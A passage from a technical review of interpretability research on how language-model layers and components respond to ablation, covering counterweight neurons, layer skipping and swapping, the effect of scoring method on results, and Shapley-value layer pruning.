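A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, meaning it supports the verdict more as the core signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the correct verdict's lead by 2.1 in the normal run but raised it by 3.9 after the team strongly reversed the core signal. Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contribution at two others to within about 9% of its range, which is hard to reconcile with the components switching suddenly.

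The team chose these components because their weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components. Evidence from Pythia-410M suggests that there is more than one mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that removing ten retrieval heads one by one reduced copy suppression almost to zero, as the counterweight account predicts, while backup heads increased their contribution. But the backup heads did not respond when the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' own inputs, so they must react to something else that changes between the two sets of heads.

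The two accounts imply different contributions to the normal prediction. A truly dormant backup contributes nothing. A counterweight contributes negatively, and it appears to help after a removal because that negative contribution is gone.

### Skipping and swapping whole layers

Csordás and colleagues used layer skipping to measure how much layers depend on one another. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and compared each later layer's output with its output in the normal run:

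relative change = ‖c_l′ − c_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

Here c_l is the vector a_l + m_l that layer l normally adds, c_l′ is what it adds when an earlier layer is skipped, and the bars denote length. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts so that a rare dependence would show up. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half did.

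They also skipped layers only at the earlier positions in a text and measured the predictions at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the stack barely changed those predictions, except for some layers at the very top. Most late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction at the current position without computing anything that later tokens use. A removal experiment that measures only the next token would miss this difference between the halves.

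They measured output change as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. This works well for detecting reordering layers. Even with no layers after it, layer B has a distance of 0.245, compared with 0.190 for layer A, which raises the target's probability in the ordinary way. But the distance does not show whether a change favours the target.

The weak dependence between late layers can be compatible with the Hydra effect, because a later layer's output can change very little in overall length but considerably along the one direction that raises the target's logit. The two findings also come from different models and prompts.

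Belrose and colleagues had already found that deleting any layer except the first hardly raised perplexity. Lad and colleagues ran a larger comparison on a million tokens of text, deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they deleted or swapped layers away from the two ends, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of the computation matters less than having both layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was also very harmful in Pythia.

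From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion does severe damage; attention is mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text | Classifiers improve and patching effects grow, but logit lens readings hardly approach the output |
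| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate tokens | Neurons that raise particular tokens become common; readings approach the output |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that no longer help | Neurons that lower particular tokens outnumber the others; deletion does severe damage again |

Scores based on lens readings are low for the second stage, since the features it builds don't yet make particular tokens more likely. The stages are averages over many tokens, their boundaries are blurred, and Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. They explain the robustness of the middle layers by suggesting that many small contributions combine to produce the result, so removing one seldom changes it. Self-repair could produce the same robustness, and deletion alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

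### How the test changes the result

How well a model tolerates losing layers also depends on the task and how it is scored. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found initial evidence that deep layers matter less for answering knowledge questions than for reasoning. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they scored the likelihood of the given options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out an answer, removing a middle or deep layer also lowered scores substantially.

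The difference between gathering probability onto the answer options and ordering them may explain part of this. A likelihood test compares the options only with one another. If removing a layer cut their combined probability from 96% to 1% but did not change their order, the test would show no loss, even though a model that had to write its answer would usually write something other than one of the options.

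Small errors also accumulate in longer answers. If removing a layer gave each token an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer would have a 37% chance of containing no errors. Song and colleagues found drops of more than 50 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, including the last. They interpret such results as evidence that reasoning relies on deeper layers, but accumulated errors could produce a similar pattern.

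Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested layer removal on 200 problems with one-token answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They removed each layer of Llama 3.1 8B in turn and measured the correct token's log probability and how often that token ranked first. Both fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle. Errors can't accumulate across tokens in a one-token answer, so some layers must contribute to the arithmetic itself. These were roughly the same layers whose removal hurt the model on GSM8K.

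Removing single layers left summaries of news articles largely stable. Removing layer 24 of Mistral 7B didn't lower its score on the tasks, but the model kept generating text after a valid answer. Measured by accuracy, that layer's contribution would be zero, even though it affects whether the model stops.

### Removing layers in combination

Removing one layer at a time misses layers that can replace each other, so some researchers estimate Shapley values instead. Zhang and colleagues found the highest values in sublayers near the bottom of the stack, and they also removed sublayers one at a time. In Llama 3 8B, removing one of the three sublayers with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy by 29.3% on average, compared with 1.6% for one of the other 61. Each of those 61 therefore seems almost unimportant on its own, but together they account for most of the total Shapley value.

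Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, sample sets from the whole stack, where Zhang and colleagues removed only a few neighbouring sublayers. They run the model with various random sets of layers missing and score each set by

original perplexity / perplexity with the set removed

A small neural network then learns to predict this score for sets they haven't run, so estimating the Shapley values takes little compute. Their results suggest that a layer's importance depends on which others are present. In one example, layers 27 and 10 were the two least important when removed one at a time, but removing layers 10 and 11 together gave a slightly lower perplexity (15.43) than removing 27 and 10 (15.45). A gap that small on ten text samples is weak evidence by itself. They also found that the middle layers changed rank as more layers were removed, which is stronger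 evidence.

Choosing which layers to remove by estimated Shapley value usually did less damage than older methods. With nine layers removed from Llama 3 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 45, compared with 64 for the best alternative, which re-tests the model after each deletion. With twelve removed, the Shapley method did worse on Wikipedia text, at 305 against 127, but still did better on two other collections of text. A Shapley value averages a layer's effect over many sets of layers, so choosing layers this way may not find the best set to remove. Ding and colleagues also measure perplexity over whole texts, so their values apply to prediction in general and could differ greatly from a layer's contribution to one target token on one prompt.
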